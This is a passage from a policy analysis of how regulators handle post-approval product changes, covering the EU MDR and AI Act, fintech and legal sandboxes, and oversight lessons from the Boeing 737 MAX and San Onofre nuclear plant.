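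The shortage of reviewers also affects how makers use the significant-change test. A maker that isn't sure whether a change is significant can simply apply for certification if that takes a few weeks, but if it takes more than a year, the maker has a strong reason to decide that the change isn't significant or to abandon it.

### Did early preparation pay?

A firm that got its MDR certificate in early 2022 had paid for studies, staff and a notified body while its slower rivals waited. It could reasonably have expected some of those rivals to leave the market in May 2024. Suppose one rival's departure would have brought the firm an extra $100,000 a month. The extension let the rival stay until the end of 2028, about 55 months longer, so the firm would lose about $5.5 million it had counted on when it decided to prepare.

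The early firm's certificate also lets it make significant changes while keeping its product on the market, although its notified body still has to approve the substantial ones. If the certificate lets it sell one update 12 months sooner, and each month is worth $0.6 million as in the earlier example, it gains $7.2 million, more than it lost from its rival's extension. A maker of surgical staples with nothing new to release has no comparable gain and is $5.5 million worse off than it expected.

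So early preparation was probably profitable for firms whose products change often and a poor investment for many others. I infer this from the firms' incentives, because the official figures cover applications and certificates but not profits. To test it, researchers would need to match the date of each firm's certificate with its later sales and updates.

Certificates expire, which adds to the cost of getting one early. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which covers the reform because EU device law applies in Northern Ireland, says they currently last five years at most. A certificate from early 2022 runs out in early 2027, nearly two years before a late rival with a lower-risk device needs its first. The early firm could therefore be paying for a second assessment before its rival has finished paying for its first.

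To benefit from the 2023 extension, late firms had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by September 2024. This stopped them from ignoring the law entirely, but it only required them to start the review process, and the extension gave nothing to firms that had already completed it.

Repeated extensions also encourage firms to wait. Suppose preparing on time costs $1 million more than preparing late, and missing a real deadline costs $6 million in lost sales. A firm should then prepare on time unless it thinks the chance of another extension is above five in six. After two or three extensions, many firms might think so. If they all wait, the regulator faces the same shortage as the deadline approaches and has to grant another extension.

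A regulator that might have to move a deadline could protect firms that comply early by giving them a benefit they keep even if the deadline moves. For example, it could start every certificate's five-year term at the final deadline, or review those firms' updates first. The EU could have done either without withdrawing thousands of products in 2024.

### The 2025 reform

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a broader revision of the device rules. The evaluation behind the proposal had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks, uncertainty for firms and delays in patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) adds that notified bodies applied the law inconsistently. It puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion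 a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs.

The proposal would sort changes to certified devices into three groups, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025). A manufacturer could make some changes without telling its notified body beforehand, and others after notifying it but without waiting for approval. The rest would need approval first. For the X-ray program, examples might be, in order, a new screen layout, a security patch and a retrained model, though the notified body would have to decide which changes belong in each group.

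The notified body and the maker could also agree on a change plan like those the FDA approves. The maker could then make the listed changes without prior notification, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says the plans could cover changes to the quality system as well as the device, and links them to AI. A plan for retraining would let the X-ray maker release improvements that the transition rule now discourages.

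In the United States, one agency approves every plan, but in the EU many notified bodies would do so, and makers choose and pay them. If one body accepts a non-inferiority margin of 10 points and another insists on 3, a maker with a weak testing programme has a reason to choose the first. A maker that wants to show hospitals how carefully it tests could choose the stricter body, but it benefits more from a strict plan if hospitals can see the difference. The Commission also wants stronger supervision of notified bodies, which could narrow these gaps if supervisors compare the actual plans.

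Manufacturers may also have to wait to benefit from the relaxed rules. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) points out that the change rules would go into the annex that sets out notified bodies' duties, so these bodies would first have to rewrite their procedures and perhaps their contracts with manufacturers. Baker McKenzie suggests that manufacturers could ask for the relaxed standards themselves. Large firms with regulatory lawyers are presumably the most likely to do so.

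Other parts of the proposal affect how useful a change plan is. The Commission wants to set maximum times for notified bodies' assessments, according to RAPS. Faster ordinary assessments would make a plan less advantageous. Certificates would also generally no longer expire, the UK government explains, although notified bodies would continue periodic risk-based reviews. If the proposal became law before their certificates ran out, firms that were certified early would avoid a second full assessment.

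Monitoring would also become lighter. Makers would write fewer periodic safety reports and have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. These changes would reduce paperwork, but they are poorly suited to change plans, which depend on finding faults quickly after release.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, argues in its statement *Medizinprodukte* against lowering the requirements for everyone. It suggests lighter checks and lower costs for makers that have demonstrated high quality and safety. Its members earn money from checks, so it has an interest in opposing a general cut. But the proposal deserves attention because it would give makers a reason to do better than the minimum, which is closer to safety competition. It would need a reliable way to tell which makers qualify, and the FDA spent five years looking for one without success.

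The proposal isn't law yet. In *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026), Simmons & Simmons expected it to be adopted by the summer of 2026, but member states were still examining it in June, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December and largely kept the Commission's text, as RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. The full Parliament was also due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

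The member states agreed their position on 8 December. Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform* welcomes parts of it but criticises it for keeping the duty to recertify, which means firms that certified early may still face a second assessment. Parliament and the member states have to agree on a single text before the rules change, and until then makers of legacy devices still have to avoid significant changes to them.

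### Planned changes under the AI Act

Another EU law, the AI Act of 2024, already allows for changes agreed in advance. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to show, in a conformity assessment, that the systems meet its requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after sale, a change doesn't count as substantial if the maker defined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 3(23), which defines the term, also excludes changes that the maker planned for in the first assessment.

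Khan and Saeed point out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the description needs. The X-ray maker could write only that it will retrain the program on new images to improve accuracy, which would cover almost any retraining. Or it could set out a full test protocol with a minimum accuracy, as it would in an FDA change plan, and then it could release only versions that pass. Unless standards or assessors require such a protocol, a maker that commits to stricter testing has less freedom to update than one that submits a vague description.

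Khan and Saeed propose that, until standards exist, retraining should count as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the maker's documentation. This cautious reading covers improvements as well as losses, so a maker that retrains its program to find more collapsed lungs could need a new assessment, presumably unless it had planned the change properly. The reading is safe for patients in the short run, but it brings back the main problem with the transition rule.

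A change can also come from outside the firm. In one of Khan and Saeed's hypothetical examples, a company sells a system built on another company's general-purpose model to rank patients by how urgently they need care. The developer retrains the model, and the system starts to rank patients differently even though the seller has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed would treat this as a substantial modification and have the seller return to the last validated version while it arranges a new assessment. The seller can do that only if the developer still offers the old version, so it needs a contract that guarantees access to that version and advance notice of changes.

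The two laws also use different tests, which complicates updates for device makers. The device guidance on significant changes covers only legacy devices, and its categories don't match the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification. An update could pass under one law and need a new assessment under the other. Khan and Saeed recommend making both decisions together, which should let the maker identify problems under both laws before it starts solving either.

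Few firms have had to deal with this yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as screening job applicants, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. By then, a firm that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline had already spent most of the money, much like the makers that got their MDR certificates early.

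The Commission's device reform would remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk category, according to Medical Device Network. This could happen before the high-risk rules apply to them. The Digital Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The TÜV-Verband warns that exemptions from the AI Act, together with fewer independent checks, could create new risks for patients. If the reform passes in its proposed form before August 2028, the X-ray maker would agree its change plan with a notified body under device law, and any preparation for Article 43(4) would be useful only as a first draft.

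## Allowing limited live trials: fintech sandboxes

Under EU device law, a firm must produce evidence before selling a significantly changed product. A regulatory sandbox reverses that order by letting the firm sell to a small group of customers first. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened the first one in 2016. By 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

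### How a trial works

A 2022 guide from the FCA sets five conditions for entry. The product has to be for the UK financial market, be genuinely innovative and benefit consumers. The firm has to need the sandbox, perhaps because its product doesn't fit the existing rules, and be ready to start, which generally means having a working version. To judge consumer benefit, the FCA also asks how the firm will protect customers from the risks of its business model.

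These conditions favour novelty, which may count against a firm whose main selling point is safety. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* warns applicants against conventional products and "only marginal improvements on existing services". A lender that had halved the number of mistakes in an ordinary loan product might struggle to get into the sandbox.

The FCA aims to screen applications within two to three weeks and decide on those that remain in another 8 to 12 weeks. A successful firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare. If it needs a licence for the trial, it applies for restricted authorisation, which lets it do only what the test plan allows, such as serving a limited number of customers. The trial normally lasts around six months. Afterwards the firm reports its results and can apply to have the restrictions removed.

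A firm can expect to wait 40 to 45 weeks from applying to finishing the trial, not counting the time it takes to get authorised. A sandbox therefore helps a firm reach its first customers sooner more than it speeds up the full launch.

Sandboxes give firms only limited relief from the rules, though some firms expect an exemption. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the agency can waive or modify one of its own rules for a trial, but not national or international law. It can explain how it would interpret a rule in the firm's case. It can also promise in a letter not to take disciplinary action, but the promise ends with the trial and doesn't protect the firm from customers' claims.

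For a firm whose product changes quickly, the main attraction of a sandbox is being able to start before the design is final. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a draft thesis chapter that draws on interviews with 21 fintech firms, explains that ordinary authorisation required firms to state precisely how their product would work. Many start-ups wanted to release a basic version and rework it after each round of feedback. The sandbox let them do this cheaply, within agreed limits.

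The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the sandbox's first year, in which 146 firms applied and the agency accepted 50. By the time of the report, 41 of those had started a trial. The other nine never did, some because they couldn't secure the partners they needed. About a third of the firms that tested in the first group made major changes to their business model before launching more widely.

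Every firm needed an exit plan for closing the trial at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA and the firm then designed other safeguards for the product. One firm guaranteed to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the house's value without interest. The FCA made it hold extra capital to fund these loans. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Other firms had to undergo penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

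Most of the firms that tested automated financial advice had to have a qualified adviser check the advice. In one trial, customers received their advice immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed it was suitable. This let the firm test the whole automated process while a human could still catch a bad recommendation.

The FCA doesn't allow trials of deposit taking, insurance underwriting or the operation of certain trading venues, because of their complexity and the rules that apply to them. A failure in one of these activities could cost customers a great deal. Because the sandbox excludes them, it provides little evidence of how well limited trials control the larger risks in finance.

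### Money, survival and patents

Most of the quantitative evidence is about whether sandboxes help firms. The FCA admitted firms in groups, roughly six to ten months apart. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) uses these gaps to compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that entered later. This is fairer than a comparison with rejected firms, because the FCA eventually accepted all the firms compared.

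In Cornelli and colleagues' main sample of 56 firms, capital raised increased by about 15% after firms entered the sandbox. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, or about 50% relative to the average of 6.1%. The second result is easier to interpret because the size of the first depends partly on the units used to measure capital. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and to include those quarters the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logarithms. Other statistical methods also showed a gain in capital raised.

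They then matched sandbox firms with similar fintech firms that had never entered. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the others. A sandbox firm's chance of being granted a patent in a given quarter rose from 0.8% before entry to 1.6% afterwards.

Hellmann and colleagues examined whether the sandbox improves firms or just admits better ones. They matched 38 sandbox start-ups with 38 others from the same industries and founding years. The sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters and the others in 12.8%, which suggests that the sandbox selected stronger firms to some extent. But the sandbox firms raised money less often after entry, in 16.2% of quarters compared with 19.6% before. After adjusting for age, location, industry and date, the researchers found no significant change in fundraising after entry, and no significant growth in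 assets or staff.

The two studies conflict less than these results suggest. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that entry changed the chance of raising money by about −1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval, based on their standard errors, of about −8 to +6. That range easily includes the 3.1-point gain Cornelli and colleagues found, so Hellmann and colleagues could have missed a gain of that size because they had so few firms.

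The studies also calculate the effect of entry differently. Cornelli and colleagues let it vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive, and Hellmann and colleagues think this may explain part of the disagreement. Unless Cornelli and colleagues centred these characteristics on their averages, their main estimate describes a brand-new firm outside London without a male chief executive, rather than a typical firm. This could have raised the estimate, since they found larger gains for young firms. The choice of comparison firms probably matters less, because Hellmann and colleagues still found no gain when they compared sandbox firms only with each other.

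Hellmann and colleagues found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two quarters and three quarters later, and more of its competitors raised money after a year. This evidence is only suggestive, because they checked nine quarters for each outcome, and one or two of those 18 results could look significant by chance.

One possible explanation is that rivals copy what the regulator has accepted. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, for example, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves by completing short tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. Both good and weak safeguards could spread through an industry this way.

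### Looking for harm

Funding and survival don't measure safety, since a firm can attract investors and stay in business while giving its customers bad advice. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers.

The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) reviewed the sandbox and the agency's other support for new products. It reports a reduction of about 40% in the time taken to decide applications for authorisation. That figure excludes the weeks of help that sandbox firms received before applying, and several firms interviewed for the thesis chapter thought the sandbox was no faster or easier than the ordinary route. The FCA also found that 76% of the firms that tested in the first group were still active about two years later, compared with 57% of those it had turned away, but the difference may only reflect its selection of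 stronger firms.

The FCA thought its support might encourage firms to treat customers fairly and be more open with the regulator, but admitted it didn't have enough evidence to claim this. It said it might start to monitor complaints and rule breaches. Neither the 2017 nor the 2019 review gives the number of customers who complained or lost money in trials. In the 2017 review, one firm said that constant contact with the FCA had led it to develop more rigorous policies than it otherwise would have. Neither review gives stronger evidence that the sandbox made a firm build better safety infrastructure.

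A trial can also be too small to reveal serious harm. If a product seriously harms one customer in 1,000, a trial with 500 customers has about a 61% chance of ending with no cases. The firm could then launch to 100,000 customers and harm about 100 of them.

Still, the FCA could learn more from trials than it has published. When HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested an app with automatic savings rules, they compared the app's users with similar customers outside the trial and found that the users saved about 20% more. Firms could make the same comparison for errors and losses. In the trials of automated advice, the FCA could also have published how often the human adviser had to correct the program.

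Utah has published more direct evidence, though it concerns legal services. In 2020 its Supreme Court opened a sandbox for businesses that the ordinary rules would prohibit, such as law firms owned by non-lawyers and services in which non-lawyers or software give legal help. The businesses report what they do, and clients can complain to the office that runs the sandbox.

*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) counted 14 complaints about 76,216 services up to January 2024. Nine of them, or one for every 8,468 services, concerned a harm that the sandbox tracks, such as a wrong legal result or an unnecessary purchase. The evaluation misstates the overall complaint rate, giving it as one per 4,011 services and also as less than 0.01% of services. The correct rate is one per 5,444 services, or about 0.02%, though complaints were rare by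 any of these figures.

By April 2025 the total had reached 20 complaints, or about one per 5,869 services, according to LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025).

It is harder to tell whether this is better or worse than ordinary legal practice. An earlier Stanford study found that the reformed businesses in Utah and Arizona did not draw substantially more complaints than lawyers do, according to LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022). But Cornett and colleagues point out that nobody systematically tracks equivalent data for traditional legal services. Clients may also not realise they received bad advice, particularly if it caused them to miss a right they never knew they had. Officials audited service quality only three times in the period and found no material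 or substantial harm.

The services were also less experimental than one might expect in a sandbox. Lawyers delivered 79% of them. Only one business in the most innovative category got permission, and it withdrew without serving anyone. Cornett and colleagues don't divide the complaints by type of provider. If all nine harm-related complaints had been about the roughly 14,000 services that non-lawyers provided, there would have been about one complaint for every 1,550 of those services.

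Utah's data may become less useful. The sandbox shrank from 39 businesses in 2022 to 11 in April 2025, after political pressure and a court decision to narrow its scope. Reporting has also become less detailed, according to *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, a summary by IAALS, the research institute that did the evaluation. The pilot ends in 2027, and businesses complained that they didn't know whether they could get permanent permission afterwards. A firm that doesn't know whether it can keep operating has little reason to spend money on monitoring that would take years to pay for itself.

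### Admission as an endorsement

Critics worry that customers and investors will treat admission to a sandbox as proof that a product is safe. Some call this "riskwashing", making a product look low-risk through a superficial assessment. Interviews with firms in *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* partly support this worry. Some firms found that acceptance alone gave them credibility before any trial had begun, and in some cases FCA staff reassured banks or insurers that a planned trial was acceptable. The chapter found no sign that the FCA's checks were more superficial than in ordinary authorisation, but could neither confirm nor refute that riskwashing was taking place.

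The timing of investment supports the same conclusion. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms were already raising significantly more money in the first quarter after entry, although a trial normally lasts two quarters. The trials hadn't yet produced final results, so some investors must have been responding to admission or to the help that came with it. Utah has had a similar problem. Leaders of its sandbox were concerned that some businesses were presenting their authorisation as an endorsement from the court.

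The FCA tells applicants that it can't endorse their business, but it publishes the names of the firms it accepts, and in its 2017 review it counted investment in those firms as a sign of success. It can't easily welcome the confidence that admission gives investors and also expect customers not to share it. The FCA could reduce the problem by publishing what each trial tested, how many customers took part and what went wrong. Several interviewed firms also wanted more results shared, so that others could learn from failures.

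In response to concerns about safety, the FCA says its case officers make sure firms build appropriate safeguards into their products "during and after testing". Some safeguards plausibly do last after the test. Once a firm has fixed the weaknesses that a penetration test found, it has no reason to bring them back. But a firm has to drop a limit on customer numbers in order to grow, and human checks become expensive as it does. If an adviser spends 15 minutes on each customer, a firm with 100,000 customers a year needs about 15 full-time advisers, which defeats much of the purpose of automating the advice.

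Removing a safeguard such as an adviser's review changes the product. If an adviser corrects the program's mistakes during a trial, the trial tests the two together and can't establish that the program is safe alone. Before lifting the restrictions, the FCA could list which safeguards the firm must keep and ask for evidence that the product is safe without the rest. Firms would then have a reason to build good automatic checks during their trials, because they would reach full launch sooner than firms that had relied on advisers.

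### Sandboxes for AI

Several of the newer AI sandboxes relax fewer rules than their name implies. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox (2025) offers financial firms technical resources and regulatory expertise for developing and testing AI models. Firms mainly use it to experiment, so there is little need to suspend rules that protect customers. The FCA's AI Live Testing, which also began in 2025, is for firms ready to use an AI system in the market. The FCA helps them work out how to evaluate and monitor the system, but they must still follow the ordinary rules.

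The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes in which firms can develop and test AI systems under supervision before selling them. A firm that keeps to its agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end, the firm receives a report that assessors must take into account favourably, with the aim of speeding up the system's conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. This comes closer than the FCA's scheme to rewarding safety work with a faster assessment, but only if the report describes how safe the system proved to be and not merely that the firm took part. The authorities' annual reports must cover incidents, so the EU could eventually have the data on harm that the FCA's reviews lack.

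American proposals go further in waiving rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI developers apply to the White House science office for exemptions from federal regulations. Each exemption would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten in total. Applicants would have to explain how they would manage risks to health, safety and consumers' finances. The office would report to Congress on which waived rules to change or repeal. To judge that fairly, it would need to know how much harm occurred with and without each rule, not just which companies had used a waiver without an obvious disaster.

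Some states are pursuing narrower waivers. LawNext reports that Washington has approved a legal sandbox modelled on Utah's but emphasising technology, and that Minnesota is considering one focused on AI. These would presumably relax the rules on who may practise law. Utah has let businesses apply for such waivers since 2020, yet by April 2025 no business in its sandbox was using software to give legal help without a lawyer's oversight. The Stanford researchers suggest that the state's legal market may be too small to justify the investment, and that repeated changes to the sandbox made investing too uncertain.

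A limit on customer numbers works best when each customer can lose only a limited amount and no one else is harmed. This is roughly true of a savings app. It is much less true of an AI system that one user could use to harm thousands of other people, so the regulator would also have to limit what such a system can do.

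## Monitoring the firm and withdrawing permission

Once a firm can release updates without review, the regulator finds out about most faults only after the product is in use. It can then respond only by asking the firm to act or by taking something away from it. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants let firms approve much of their own work, so they have decades of experience with this, including a well-documented failure in each field.

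### What to arrange before the first update

For the X-ray program, the regulator would need regular results for each version and each type of patient, with the radiologist's final reading next to the program's output. It would also need prompt reports of serious incidents, including those the firm blames on the hospital. Its auditors should be able to inspect the firm's logs without notice and talk to staff without managers present. The firm would need a rollback tool that it has tested, since an untested one may fail when it is first needed.

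The regulator should also decide in advance which results will make it act. Otherwise it has to choose a threshold during a crisis, while the firm disputes the figures. Suppose the program normally misses 5% of collapsed lungs, and more than 10 misses in 100 confirmed cases triggers action. A program working normally would cross that line about 1% of the time, and one whose miss rate has risen to 15% would cross it about 90% of the time. But if the regulator checks 100 new cases every month, a program working normally has about a 13% chance of causing a false alarm each year. The first breach should therefore probably lead to an investigation, unless patients are in immediate danger.

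If the investigation confirms a problem, the regulator could first stop the firm from releasing new features, then make it return to an earlier version, then suspend its permission to update without review, and finally order the product off the market. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes a similar approach to inspections. Every plant gets a minimum set of inspections, and plants whose performance falls below defined thresholds get more, as the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) explains.

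Suspending the permission to skip review is a useful middle step because hospitals keep the product. In the earlier example, that permission was worth $6 million a year to the X-ray firm. Suppose the firm could save $1 million a year by neglecting its monitoring, and would lose the permission for a year if the regulator found out. The firm would profit from neglect unless the chance of discovery was above one in six. Poor monitoring also makes discovery less likely, so the regulator needs audits that don't rely on the firm's own reports. It should also keep a fast route open for repairs during a suspension, so that patients don't wait longer for them because of the firm's misconduct.

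### When customers depend on the product

A regulator's threat to withdraw a product becomes less credible as more people rely on it. Suppose a fault in the X-ray program delays treatment for 5 patients a month, but removing the program from every hospital would delay treatment for 20. A regulator that cares about patients will leave it in place, and the firm knows this. If the small rival's program had the same fault, the regulator could ban it with little harm to patients, because its few customers could switch to another product. The large firm therefore has less to fear from the regulator, even though its fault harms more people.

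The regulator can reduce this problem by making sure customers have an alternative. It could require hospitals to keep a working procedure for days when the program is off, or require the firm to keep supporting the previous version. It can also use penalties that do not affect existing customers, such as a limit on new sales.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check the company's work on the agency's behalf. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that the FAA's designees, who include such employees, did more than 90% of its certification work.

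The fullest account of how this went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In March 2017, it approved the MAX, the twelfth variant, by amending the existing certificate, which let Boeing keep some features that a new type of aircraft might not have been allowed. For example, Boeing didn't have to install a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritise several warnings at once, because the FAA accepted that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

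The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It used readings from only one sensor, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018, false readings from that sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157.

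Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from its planned regression testing of the aircraft's electronics. It later rewarded the chief project engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The employees chose to present it as an addition to an existing system, and one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed. The committee has no evidence that this person told the agency. A firm's choice of words can therefore influence how closely a regulator examines a change, even when the regulator makes the formal decision.

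The FAA also lacked important facts about MCAS. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to share the test result with the agency.

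In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the agency agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

In 2016, one of Boeing's reviewers raised concerns inside the company about repeated activations and faulty sensor readings, both of which contributed to the crashes. Boeing didn't deal with the concerns properly, and the reviewer didn't pass them to the FAA. In a company survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

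The period between the two MAX crashes shows why a regulator needs triggers for withdrawing permission. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency had already warned pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came three months later. A rule requiring the FAA to ground aircraft above a set level of predicted risk would have forced it either to act on the estimate or to explain publicly why the estimate was wrong.

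The FAA's other sanctions varied greatly between companies. It investigated Xtra Aerospace, the small Florida company that had rebuilt the faulty Lion Air sensor, and revoked its repair certificate within a year of the crash because it kept poor records and hadn't shown that it had adequate equipment and trained staff. Boeing had knowingly delivered aircraft without the working alert for disagreement between the two sensors that the approved design required. According to the committee, the FAA still hadn't held Boeing to account for this by September 2020.

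The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the EU and Canada. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. The people who decided in 2013 how to describe MCAS were aware of the schedule every day, but they probably didn't expect a penalty this large, which should have been enough to make any company careful.

### Restoring Boeing's powers

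Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can operate the flight controls without a command from the pilots. Under this law, Boeing would probably have had to disclose the simulator test. The FAA must also approve each employee who represents it at a manufacturer, and a company that interferes with their work can face civil penalties. Before the agency delegates approval of a new critical system, it has to check the underlying assumptions about how pilots will react.

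The Act also required a modern crew-alerting system on airliners certified after December 2022. Boeing hadn't finished certifying the last two versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. As with the EU's extensions for medical devices, lawmakers relaxed the deadline once a major supplier was about to miss it.

The FAA has also returned some of the powers it took away. Boeing used to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA took over this job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued the certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) reported that their findings over eight months were comparable. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has been allowed to issue all of them again.

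Other regulators could copy this comparison, because both sets of inspectors examined similar aircraft over the same period. But Boeing knew which weeks it was responsible for certification, and it knew it would regain its powers if its findings matched the FAA's. Its findings might differ from what the FAA would find now that Boeing issues every certificate. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits. It could also take over certification for a few randomly chosen weeks each year and compare the findings again.

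Airways points out that the decision covers individual aircraft and doesn't put Boeing in charge of certifying the MAX or 787 designs, the stage at which MCAS went wrong. The FAA has stayed more closely involved in design work. When it approved the MAX-7 version of the aircraft in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The process took almost a decade, although some of that time went into design changes and extra tests that the agency required.

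The FAA has also used a penalty that is easier to sustain than a grounding. After a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing's production of the aircraft. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the limit rose gradually from 38 a month to 47 by the summer of 2026. If Boeing could have built and sold 47 a month all along, the original limit reduced its output by 108 aircraft a year. Airlines could keep flying the MAXs they already had, so the FAA was under less pressure to lift the limit.

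### Changes at nuclear plants

Since 1962, a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, has let American nuclear operators make some changes to their plants without prior approval. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires an operator to get a licence amendment if a change alters the plant's technical specifications, which set its operating limits, or meets any of eight criteria.

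Four of the criteria cover changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of a known accident, the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either. Another two cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The seventh covers changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material. The eighth applies if the operator departs from the methods of analysis in its safety report, which describes the plant and sets out the case for its safety.

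The four risk criteria restrict repairs less than the FDA's rules do, because they cover only increases in risk. An operator can often make a change that reduces the likelihood of an accident without an amendment, provided the change doesn't meet one of the other criteria. The operator must keep a written evaluation of why the change didn't need an amendment, and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years.

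According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, operators carried out about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year under the rule. At a typical reactor, the operator screened about 475 changes to decide whether each needed a full evaluation against the eight criteria, and carried out only about five full evaluations. Operators therefore settled roughly 99% of the changes they screened without a full evaluation.

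### The San Onofre steam generators

Southern California Edison ran two reactors at San Onofre, near San Diego. Their steam generators, large heat exchangers that use heat from the reactor to make steam, were wearing out. In 2006 the company told the NRC that it would replace them under 10 CFR 50.59. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed 23.6 tons more. Edison concluded in its evaluation that it needed licence amendments only for some related technical specifications. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under the rule since 1989, and six had done so after a licence amendment.

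In January 2012, less than a year after Edison finished installing the generators in Unit 3, one of the tubes leaked. The leak itself posed little danger, since the estimated dose to a member of the public was 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. But inspectors found that more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests, so they might have failed in some accidents. Edison proposed running Unit 2 at up to 70% power for 150 days before inspecting its tubes again. In June 2013, it gave up and closed both reactors permanently. It had expected the replacement project to cost about $680 million.

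The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that Edison had broken the rule by not getting approval first. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office thought, in hindsight, that Edison should have requested an amendment, and he told the Inspector General that the NRC wouldn't have approved the design. Another senior official said he couldn't tell whether Edison had needed an amendment, because of possible gaps in its screening. At least 14 methods of analysis had changed without being mentioned in the screening.

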